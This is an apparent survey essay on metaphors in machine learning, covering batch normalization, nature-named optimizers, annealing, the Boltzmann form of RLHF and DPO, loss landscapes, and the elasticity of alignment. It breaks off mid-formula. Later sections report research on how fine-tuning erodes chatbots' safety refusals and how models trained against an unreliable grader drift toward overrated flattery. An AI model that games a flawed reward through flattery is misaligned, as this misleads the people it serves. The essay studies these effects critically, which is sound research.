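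Later work has complicated the new account but has not revived the old one. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), a thesis, describes a second rival explanation, in which normalization makes very deep networks behave like shallower ones early in training. Researchers who imitated that effect by other means got similar results without normalization. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, showed that a supporting lemma of the 2018 paper, that normalization brings the best weights closer to the starting point, does not hold in general. In their counterexample, a single unit starts with the best weights for three data points. After normalization those weights are no longer optimal, so the nearest optimum is farther away. The counterexample does not refute the smoothness bound.

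Textbooks have been slower to change. In September 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still described later layers as "constantly chasing a moving target", and in November *Deep Learning for Physicists* still said that normalization resolves internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives both accounts and calls them complementary, which gives the older one more credit than the measurements support. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), newer architectures increasingly use a form of normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. Engineers could use batch normalization successfully for years while believing the wrong explanation of it, so a method's success is poor evidence for the metaphor that came with it.

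### Optimizers with animal and musical names

In optimization, borrowed names made old methods look new. A metaheuristic is a general recipe for searching among possible solutions when exact methods would take too long. Since about 2000, researchers have published many metaheuristics named after fireflies, bats, cuckoos, whales and jazz musicians. In 2015 the operations researcher Kenneth Sörensen argued that this was leading the field away from scientific rigor. He said researchers were justifying their methods with stories about nature, in vocabulary that hid what the methods shared with existing ones. They then showed that the methods beat some competitors on test problems, without asking why.

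Harmony search, from 2001, is his kind of case. It treats a candidate solution as a chord that a band keeps improving. In 2010 Dennis Weyland argued that it is a special case of evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates from the 1960s. The translation is nearly word for word:

| Harmony search | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|
| Harmony | Candidate solution |
| Harmony memory | Population |
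| Choosing each note from a remembered harmony | Recombining several parents |
| Pitch adjustment | Mutation |
| Dropping the worst harmony | Keeping the best candidates |

Zong Woo Geem, one of the inventors of harmony search, disputed that the two are the same. But every main operation is accounted for, so it is hard to see what the musical metaphor adds.

The grey wolf optimizer of 2014 has a more damaging problem. Each "wolf" is a candidate solution *x* that moves toward the three best candidates found so far. For a single leader at position *p*, the rule is

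$$x_{\text{new}} = p - A\,\lvert Cp - x\rvert$$

where *C* is a random number between 0 and 2, and *A* is a random number whose range shrinks as the search goes on. Suppose a wolf already stands exactly where the leader is, so *x* = *p*. It will then move by |*A*| × |*C* − 1| × |*p*|. That is zero if the leader is at zero, and it grows with the leader's distance from zero. The search therefore settles most precisely around zero, whatever the problem. Many standard test functions happen to have their best solution at zero, which made the algorithm look excellent. In 2019 Peifeng Niu and colleagues reported that its performance deteriorated as they moved the best solution away from there.

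Christian Camacho-Villalón, Marco Dorigo and Thomas Stützle analyzed several of these algorithms component by component. In 2020 they concluded that the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms contained nothing new, and they later reached the same conclusion about the moth-flame, whale and antlion algorithms. They classed all six as variants of particle swarm optimization, a method from 1995. Dorigo invented ant colony optimization, so he presumably did not object to animal metaphors in general. In 2022 a large group of researchers published a call for action against repackaging old ideas in new metaphors, and some journals now reject papers that do this.

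### Annealing and diffusion

Other loans have given researchers working methods. Annealing means heating a metal and cooling it slowly, so that its atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi used the idea for problems such as placing components on computer chips. Their algorithm, simulated annealing, makes a small random change to the current solution and keeps it if the cost goes down. If the cost goes up by Δ, the algorithm keeps the change anyway with probability

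$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where *T* starts high and falls gradually. A change that raises the cost by 1 survives 37% of the time when *T* is 1, and less than 1% of the time when *T* is 0.2. The early tolerance for bad moves helps the search escape from mediocre solutions.

The acceptance rule came from a 1953 method for simulating matter. If the moves meet some conditions, such as being able to get from any solution to any other, a search that runs long enough at a fixed *T* will visit each solution with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power −cost/*T*, so the lowest-cost solutions dominate as *T* falls. The proof also applies when the solutions are not arrangements of atoms. In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman proved that sufficiently slow cooling finds the best solution with a probability approaching 1. That schedule is far too slow for most purposes, so practitioners cool faster and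 give up the guarantee. The physics was also useful in practice. A material's specific heat changes sharply when its atoms begin to order themselves, and Kirkpatrick and his colleagues used the corresponding quantity, the variance of the cost divided by *T*², to decide where to slow the cooling.

Diffusion models, which generate many of the images people see online, have a similar history. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed from nonequilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that are still changing, such as ink spreading through water. They added noise to training images in small steps until only noise was left, and trained a network to undo each step. A mathematical result about diffusion makes this feasible. If the steps are small enough, each backward step has the same bell-shaped form as a forward one, so the network has to estimate only a mean and a spread rather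 than an arbitrary distribution. Jonathan Ho and colleagues obtained high-quality images with a version of this method in 2020. The physics was not necessary, since Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had arrived at a closely related method from statistics in 2019.

Annealing and diffusion each borrowed a relation that someone had already proved, and the algorithms met the conditions of the proof. A person who knew the physics could therefore say something about how the algorithm would behave before running it. The grey wolf optimizer has equations too, but nothing known about wolves implies anything about the minimum of a function. Borrowing from a respectable science isn't enough either. The gravitational search algorithm of 2009 moves candidate solutions by mutual attraction, but Melvin Gauci and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the attraction in its formula doesn't depend on distance. This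 comparison involves some hindsight, because annealing and diffusion are famous for having worked, but the difference in what the algorithms borrowed was already visible in the original papers.

### Whether "neuron" and "vector" held researchers back

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, write that the words "neuron" and "vector" "proved a hindrance" to understanding language models' internal states. A layer's state is a long list of numbers. In their view, "neuron", a word from biology, made each number look like a real object, and "vector", a word from physics, suggested that each position has a meaning, as the three coordinates of a point in space do. Researchers therefore tried to interpret positions one at a time and got confusing results, such as a single unit in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick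 and wild boars.

The part about "vector" is weak. Physicists can rotate their coordinate axes without changing the velocity they are describing, so anyone who took the physics seriously would expect the individual positions in a vector to be arbitrary. Solinsky and Pakhomov make this argument, using a change of axes, to explain why single positions can be hard to interpret. They also rely on sparse autoencoders, a method that depends on thinking about vectors. These networks re-express a state as a short list of active features, each of which corresponds to a direction.

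The case against the term "neuron" is stronger. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) reports that the earliest interpretability work was inspired by "grandmother cells" and "Jennifer Aniston neurons", brain cells that supposedly respond to one particular person, and so looked for meaning in single units. This is evidence that the metaphor influenced research, but it doesn't show that the influence was harmful. Single units are also the easiest part of a network to read, and researchers might well have started there even if the founders had called them "cells of a table".

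As evidence of the harm, Solinsky and Pakhomov cite *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), by Dey, Taylor and colleagues. The study examined AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, not a language model. It compared single neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In one layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance, while the same share took 2,782 neurons. Some such advantage was guaranteed, because principal components are defined by how much variance they capture. A test with 22 participants is more informative. On average, they found it easier to recognize a coherent progression in pictures generated from components than in those generated from neurons. In most layers, removing the top components also reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons.

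The most direct evidence on language models supports using neurons as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) reports that tracing a model's computations through individual neurons worked as well as tracing them through sparse autoencoder features and produced equally sparse circuits. These neurons are in the parts of the model where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which gives the individual positions a special status. Solinsky and Pakhomov concede that such functions concentrate some meaning in single neurons. Their complaint is more plausible for the states passed between layers, where no such function acts. The word "neuron" probably misled researchers who took it as a reason to read those states one number at a time, but it led them to a usable unit in the nonlinear layers.

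## Energy and temperature in preference training

Simulated annealing relies on the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible state of a system at a given temperature. The same formula appears in preference training because of the KL penalty. "Energy" and "temperature" therefore have exact meanings there, and anyone can check by algebra which of their physical properties carry over.

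### Deriving the optimum

For a given prompt, the aim of RLHF is to find the policy π that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The sums run over all possible answers *y*. The reward is *r*(*y*), the answer's probability under the reference model is π_ref(*y*), and β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, find the best policy without calculus:

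1. Divide the expression by −β. This flips its sign, so the task is now to minimize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

2. Since *r*/β is the logarithm of *e* to the power *r*/β, move it inside the other logarithm:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

3. This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to 1. Divide them by their sum, *Z*, to get a proper probability distribution π\*. The expression then equals the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log *Z*.

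4. *Z* does not depend on π, so only the KL divergence can change. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\* itself:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
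|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

At β = 1 the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each of these by their sum, 1.98, gives the fourth column.

### The Boltzmann mapping

In physics, the probability of finding a system at energy *E* is

$$P(E) = \frac{g\,e^{-E/kT}}{Z}$$

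where *T* is the temperature, *k* is a constant that converts it into units of energy, and *g* is the number of arrangements that have that energy. The two formulas match term by term:

| Physics | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Energy, *E* | Reward with its sign reversed, −*r* |
| Temperature, *kT* | β |
| Number of arrangements, *g* | Reference probability |
| Partition function, *Z* | The sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1 |
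| Free energy (average energy minus temperature times entropy) | The RLHF objective with its sign reversed |

An energy-based model defines probabilities by giving each possibility an energy, and the optimum of RLHF is such a model. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this form follows from the objective, whichever algorithm the developers use.

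"Cooling" here means lowering β. As β falls, probability moves toward the answer with the highest reward, and at β = 0.1 answer C has more than 99.9% of it. Raising β moves the policy back toward the reference model, and at β = 10 the probabilities are 0.67, 0.21 and 0.12. By analogy with a hot gas, which spreads evenly over all its states, each would be a third. High β does spread probability evenly if developers drop the reference model and reward entropy instead, a setup that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) analyzes.

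Other properties of physical energy carry over. Physicists can put the zero of energy wherever they like, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. Only the ratio *r*/β matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 in one company's training can therefore be called "colder" than 0.5 in another's only if their rewards are on the same scale. If developers train to the optimum at β = 1, make the result the new reference model and train again with the same rewards and β, they reach the optimum for β = 0.5 with the original reference model.

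The likeness is a formal analogy, and the formula is not specific to physics. Dymetman (2026) recounts in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that control theorists found the same formula in the 2000s and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula statistically, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates that belief.

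The exponential comes from the choice of penalty. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) show that among a broad family of penalties only the KL divergence produces an exponential, while others produce power laws. With a squared penalty, which produces a power law, the optimum in the example at β = 1 would be 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. A developer who switched to that penalty could no longer use the Boltzmann formula.

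### What the formula has made possible

The most widely used result is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Nobody can calculate *Z* for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model of human choices uses only the difference between two rewards, and log *Z* is the same for both answers, so it cancels. In the example, the difference between C and A at β = 1 is log(0.37/0.10) − log(0.35/0.70), which recovers the original reward gap of 2. DPO puts this difference into the usual loss for fitting a reward model, and so trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs:

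$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here *y*_w is the answer the annotator chose, *y*_l is the rejected one, and σ stands for the Bradley-Terry formula. The 1953 simulation method behind annealing similarly avoids the partition function by comparing two states at a time.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time, and did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

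Later work has used the energy-based form more broadly. *Advantage Matching* (2026) uses it as the basis of a training method for reasoning. Dai and Du use it to connect training with methods that leave the weights unchanged. Sampling many answers and picking one with a grader is also a search for low energy, but it needs extra computation for every prompt, whereas fine-tuning needs it only once. Developers can also combine separately learned requirements by adding their energies, which multiplies the corresponding distributions.

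Tan and Hong go further and apply equilibrium physics to a model that repeatedly revises its own answer. They make two assumptions. The reward for a revision is the quality of the new answer minus that of the old one, and the pretrained model's relative chances of moving between two answers in either direction depend only on how common each answer is in the data. Each answer *s* then has a single number, its potential *V*(*s*), that determines the ratio of forward to backward moves. Physicists call this condition detailed balance. It implies that a long chain of revisions visits answers in proportion to *e* raised to the power −*V*, with

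$$V(s) = -\frac{2h(s)}{\beta} - \log p_{\text{data}}(s) - \log Z(s)$$

where *h*(*s*) is the answer's quality, *p*_data(*s*) is its frequency in the data, and *Z*(*s*) is the partition function for revisions of *s*. The published formula omits the factor of 2, an algebra slip that does not affect the existence of the potential. Tan and Hong treat low potential as generally a sign of a better answer. But the middle term gives common answers a low potential too, so revision could settle on a popular mistake. The theorem also assumes that training reached the exact optimum.

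### Where DPO and RLHF part company

Answer B in the example has a higher reward than A, but at β = 1 the optimal policy still gives A the higher probability. The reference model's log-odds of B over A are log(0.2/0.7), or −1.25. The reward gap divided by β adds 1, leaving −0.25.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods have the same objective only if the reference model never leans too far toward the rejected answer in any pair in the data. When it does, RLHF produces a compromise between the reward and the reference model's preference, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves toward the preferred answer. They found that 45.5% of the pairs in a common dataset violated this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, at β = 0.1. The reward gap contributed only 0.20 on average, whereas the reference model's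 preferences had a standard deviation of about 47. Answer length presumably accounts for much of that spread, since the probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities.

Their condition does not seem to explain the difference between the methods. An appendix to the study acknowledges that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the condition is met. If many annotators compare A and B and 73% choose B, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a reward gap of 1, the average DPO loss has its minimum exactly at the RLHF optimum of −0.25. If the dataset contains the pair only once, with B as the winner, the loss keeps falling however far the policy moves toward B. This takes the policy away from the RLHF optimum even when the reference model already favored B. Raheja and Pochhi call this weakness overfitting to deterministic preferences. They add that DPO enforces the KL constraint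 only at the optimum, so nothing restrains the policy before it gets there.

The experiments show that DPO depends on its starting point. Yang and colleagues spoiled the reference model by training it on rejected answers from a fifth of the data. DPO then won 17% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, while their corrected method, CPO, won 28%. With the ordinary reference model and an older judge, the figures were 25% and 27%. So the correction made little difference to chat quality in the ordinary case, even though nearly half the pairs broke the condition. The main comparison did not include RLHF.

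RLHF and DPO can also differ for a more general reason: the derivation that equates them allows any probability distribution, but a network can represent only some. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that this limit can break the equivalence. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF does better when the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model cannot represent the best policy, and DPO can do better in the reverse case.

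### From the optimum to a trained model

The formula describes where training should end, but not how it gets there. PPO and GRPO optimize substitutes that only approximate the objective, and a run may end well short of the optimum. The formula predicts that answers with equal rewards keep their relative proportions from the reference model, so if the reference model solves a problem in two correct ways, the trained model should still use both. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that models trained with a standard KL penalty can instead collapse onto a few "shortcut" solutions. Unless the shortcuts earned higher rewards, these models have not reached the optimum. The penalty does little to prevent the collapse, because a policy that abandons answers holding half of the reference model's probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, incurs a penalty of only about 0.69β.

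Nothing in the training run corresponds to heat, either. Metal has a temperature because it exchanges energy with its surroundings, and two pieces in contact end up equally warm, whereas a developer chooses β. The formula gives no reason to lower β slowly, even though annealing works best with slow cooling, because the optimum at β = 0.5 is the same whatever values came before. Whether a run gets stuck depends on the loss landscape over the weights, which is different from the energy of the answers.

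The "temperature" setting that language model users can often adjust is separate from β. Dividing the next token's raw scores by this temperature also gives the Boltzmann form, but this happens after training and does not involve the reward. Suppose each of the three answers is a single token. Lowering the reference model's sampling temperature toward zero makes it always choose A, the answer with the lowest reward, while lowering β toward zero in training makes the model always choose C. If developers train at β = 1 and a user then halves the sampling temperature, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.37, 0.22 and 0.41. Training at β = 0.5 would instead give 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71.

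Writers use "temperature" in opposite senses. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a number that multiplies the reward. Raising that number concentrates the policy on the best-scoring answers, which a physicist would call cooling.

The most important limit of the mapping is that low energy means a high reward from the grader, and the grader can be wrong. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, checked a reward model against the human comparisons used to train it and found that it scored the rejected answer higher in about a quarter of the pairs. Their remedy uses "energy" in yet another sense, to mean how implausible a score is for a given answer, so a terrible answer with an appropriately low score has low energy.

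If C in the example is flattery that the grader overrates, cooling from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises its probability from 37% to 71%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies this problem in a mathematical model of training with an unreliable grader. Without a KL penalty, training ends with either all the probability on bad answers or none. Any positive β instead produces a stable mixture of good and bad answers, but when the grader is bad enough, that mixture approaches all bad answers as β goes to zero.

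## Loss landscapes, basins and springs

Writers on alignment training use "landscape" for two different surfaces. In the energy landscape behind the Boltzmann formula, the model's weights are fixed, each point is a possible answer, and lower points have higher rewards. In a loss landscape, each point is a complete setting of the weights, and its height is the training loss at that setting. Training moves the model from point to point on the loss landscape.

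### How the pictures are made

A model with 7 billion weights has a loss landscape with 7 billion horizontal dimensions, so the familiar pictures of hills and valleys are slices. To make one, a researcher starts from the trained weights θ, picks a direction *d* (a list of 7 billion numbers, usually random) and measures the loss *L* at points along the line through θ:

$$f(\alpha) = L(\theta + \alpha d)$$

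Adding a second direction turns the curve into a surface. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to chatbots' refusals. It uses 20 steps along each axis, so each surface is based on about 400 altered copies of a model.

Slices show what happens in most directions but tend to miss exceptions. The curvature of a random slice (how quickly its slope changes) is, on average, the mean of the curvatures in all directions. If the loss rises very steeply in one direction, with a curvature of 1 million, and is flat in all the others, a random slice through 7 billion dimensions will have a curvature of about 0.00014 and look perfectly flat. A slice can also show a ridge between two low points even when a path through other dimensions goes around it.

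### A ball rolling into a valley

A popular explanation of gradient descent compares the model to a ball that rolls downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. The ball's position corresponds to the weights, its height to the loss and the pull of gravity to the gradient. The comparison correctly shows that only the local slope determines the next move, so neither the ball nor the training program can head for a deeper valley behind the next hill.

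However, a ball rolls continuously, while gradient descent jumps. It moves the weights by the slope times the step size η, also called the learning rate, and only then measures the slope again. In a valley with curvature λ, where *x* is the distance from the bottom, the slope is λ*x*, so one step gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x$$

With a step size η of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5. The weight lands on the opposite slope, half as far from the bottom, and soon converges. With a curvature of 25, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, so it goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25, moving farther from the bottom each time. A ball would settle in that valley, but gradient descent cannot stay in a valley of this shape if the curvature exceeds 2/η.

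Real networks often train right at this limit. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues studied training in which every step uses the full dataset. The sharpness, meaning the largest curvature in any direction, rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behavior in language models in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* At each checkpoint, they replaced the true loss with a quadratic surface that matched its slope and curvature there, and simulated further training on it at various step sizes. In one example, the simulation was stable at the step size of the real run but diverged when they increased it by 20%. Across more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million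 to 787 million weights, they found that training was often at the edge of stability. The exceptions were runs with small batches and runs in which the step size had fallen far enough, as it usually does toward the end of training.

They also found directions of negative curvature throughout pretraining, along which the surface bends downward, as a saddle does. After the first phase of training, this curvature was at most a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature. Even so, a bowl is the wrong picture, because a quadratic surface with any negative curvature has no bottom. The simulations diverged along these directions at every step size unless the researchers corrected for them, while the real training runs remained stable.

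Cohen and colleagues saw networks move from flat regions into sharper ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for early pretraining in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* In language models with 93 million and 170 million weights, sharpness jumped after the first update and then fell steeply, which would explain why engineers start with a small step size and raise it gradually. When the researchers shortened this warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stalled. Later in training, small batches led to wider and shallower regions, and large batches led to deeper and narrower ones.

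The two results may be compatible. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it will stabilize and the step size permits the rise. The paper calls this rise a "material property" of the model, which is an odd term because the rise depends on a training setting, unlike the stiffness of steel. The ball picture is similarly misleading because it suggests that the terrain alone decides where the ball ends up, when step size and batch size also help determine how steep the final region is.

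### Sharp and flat minima

Many researchers expect a model in a wide, flat valley to do better on new data than one in a narrow, sharp valley, because the loss landscape for new data is slightly different. If the valley shifts a little sideways, the loss at a given point barely changes when the valley is wide but may change a lot when it is narrow.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a basic objection in 2017: the same model can sit in a valley of almost any sharpness. Take a network with two weights that multiplies its input first by *b* and then by *a*, and suppose that the correct output equals the input. The loss is

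$$L = (ab-1)^2$$

and at any solution the sharpness works out to 2(*a*² + *b*²). With both weights at 1, it is 4. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, it is about 200, although the network computes exactly the same function and must do equally well on new data. Large networks permit similar rescalings, because many of them allow one layer's weights to grow while the next layer's shrink to compensate.

A valley has the same width in meters however a cartographer draws the map, but there is no natural unit of distance between two settings of a network's weights. Flatness in raw units therefore cannot by itself explain why a model generalizes. It may still go along with good performance in practice, because training doesn't reach all the equivalent settings equally often. Researchers can also measure flatness more carefully. Peng and colleagues scale their random directions so that each layer changes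 in proportion to the size of its weights. In the two-weight example, this means changing both weights by the same percentage, which makes the two solutions equally flat.

### Safety basins

Peng and colleagues wanted to know why a little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. They altered the weights of four open chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, all with 7 or 8 billion weights) in random directions and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each altered copy failed to refuse. Near the original weights, the models stayed as safe as before. Beyond a certain distance, safety collapsed almost at once, while general capability declined gradually. The researchers called the safe region a "safety basin". *AsFT* (2025) later defined it formally as the part of a random two-dimensional slice where the attack success rate stays below a threshold.

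Measuring the size of the basin shows differences between models that an ordinary safety test misses. All four unaltered models complied with 2.5% or fewer of a larger set of 520 harmful requests. Their average safety across the altered copies differed more, and Peng and colleagues found that models with higher averages stayed safer after fine-tuning.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to other abilities in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety, and compared three ways of choosing the direction of the slice:

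- Along random directions, scores stayed nearly constant and then collapsed, as in Peng and colleagues' pictures. For Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions have this flat floor, at a noise level of 0.01 per weight.
- Along the worst direction they could find, every ability collapsed within a very short distance. The slice looked like a cliff.
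- Along the directions of actual fine-tuning, the results depended on the data. An official later version of Qwen lay in a direction much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions unlike the model's earlier training data, produced a narrower and steeper slice. With harmful data, safety collapsed while the other abilities survived.

The direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights therefore matters more than the distance. A statistic about random directions is a poor guide to fine-tuning, because gradient descent moves the weights in systematic directions. Fine-tuning can also move them in a harmful direction even when nobody intends harm. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2.

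The steep walls also depend on how researchers score answers. A benchmark marks each answer right or wrong. If a model always gives its most likely answer, it will keep refusing as its probability of refusing falls smoothly from 99% to 51%, then stop just below 50%. Chen and colleagues found basins when they scored answers as right or wrong, but a smooth surface when they used probabilities. They argue that the basins are more than an effect of the threshold, because inside them the models often changed their wording and still reached the correct answer. This shows that answers are more stable than wording, but the scoring could still account for much of the steepness.

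They also proved a lower limit on how much performance survives any fine-tuning at all. Suppose a model scores *p* on average when every weight receives random noise of size σ. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance *D*, the average score under the same noise will be at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B's safety, they use a σ of 0.003 and a *p* of 0.9. The formula then guarantees 61% if *D* is 0.003 and 24% if it is 0.006. But *D* is the combined distance over about 7 billion weights, and the noise itself moves them a combined distance of about 250. A single step of a standard optimizer at a typical learning rate of 0.00002 can move them by more than 1. The theorem is correct, but its guarantee may run out before the first training step is over.

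A training experiment gives better evidence that wide basins are useful in practice. Chen and colleagues pretrained a model with 127 million weights while adding random noise to the weights, which widened its basin. During later fine-tuning, the model lost less of its earlier performance than models trained in the ordinary way or with two other methods that favor flat regions. The researchers changed the basin's width directly, whereas the batch normalization studies had not directly changed smoothness. However, this small model had no safety training to lose, so the experiment leaves open whether the same method would preserve refusals.

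### Elasticity and Hooke's law

The basin metaphor describes where safety behavior survives. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that this behavior is so easily lost because language models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to their pretrained behavior when someone trains them further.

Their theorem concerns three datasets. *D*₁ is the large pretraining set, *D*₂ the much smaller alignment set and *D*₃ a still smaller disturbance. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, so they measure how well the model fits each dataset by a normalized compression rate, γ. They let the size of the disturbance grow and compare how fast the two rates change:

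$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1$$

The symbol Θ means "equal up to constant factors". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data deteriorates on the order of 10,000 times as fast. (The printed definition of γ has the opposite sign from its explanation in the text, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) The proof assumes that the datasets follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for much of the total, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

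They compare the result to springs joined end to end. Under Hooke's law, a spring's extension equals the force divided by its stiffness. The same force acts on every spring in the chain, so a spring that is ten times as stiff as another stretches a tenth as far.

| Springs in series | Language model |
|---|---|
| Stiffness of a spring | Amount of data in a dataset |
| Extension of a spring | Change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset |
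| Force, the same for every spring | Stiffness times extension, the same for every dataset |

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that moving a model back toward its starting point is easier than moving it onward. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets and saved snapshots along the way. Then they trained earlier snapshots on answers from later ones (forward) and later snapshots on answers from earlier ones (backward). The backward direction had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the losses were 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, but on a set of questions about common misconceptions they were as close as 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions use different texts, and even a perfect model has a higher loss on less predictable text, so some of the gap may come from the answers themselves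 rather than from resistance.

The second prediction, rebound, is that the further alignment has moved a model, the faster it returns. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started higher, dropped faster, then leveled off and ended lower. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). The TinyLlama result is the most relevant to the spring comparison, in which the amount of pretraining data stands for the spring's stiffness.

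### Where the spring fails

Unlike a stretched spring, which pulls back as soon as someone lets go, a model's weights stay where training left them until someone trains the model again. In the experiments, every rebound happened while the researchers were training the model on opposing data. Peking University's web page on the project describes elasticity as "an inherent tendency to retain original distributions", which could suggest, without support from the experiments, that a deployed model slowly reverts by itself.

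The theorem also assumes that one model learns from all three datasets pooled together, so that each dataset counts in proportion to its size. Developers instead train on the datasets in sequence. By the last fine-tuning, the pretraining data is no longer part of the loss and affects the result only through the weights that pretraining produced. Suppose pretraining text follows a question with another question, alignment data follows it with an answer, and there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text. A model that fitted the pooled data perfectly would answer about once in 10,000 tries, whereas an aligned model answers nearly every time. The theorem therefore does not describe the aligned model whose fragility it is meant to explain.

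The comparison also uses little of Hooke's law. An engineer can measure the force on a spring separately and predict how far it will stretch, but in the language model, "force" is only a name for dataset size times change in divergence. The analogy is formal and weak because only an inverse proportion carries over.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested elasticity more closely in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, using Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They confirmed that rebound occurs and found that it works in both directions. Models trained to give bad advice mostly stopped after a few steps of training on good advice. But models rebounded quickly however long the first training had lasted, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that deeper alignment rebounds faster.

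Their explanation does not involve the size of the pretraining data. A supervised update raises the score of the token in the training text and lowers the score of every token in proportion to its current probability. Huang and colleagues call the contribution of the lowering a "rebound force". In the simplest case it is

$$-S\sum_i p_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j q_j^2$$

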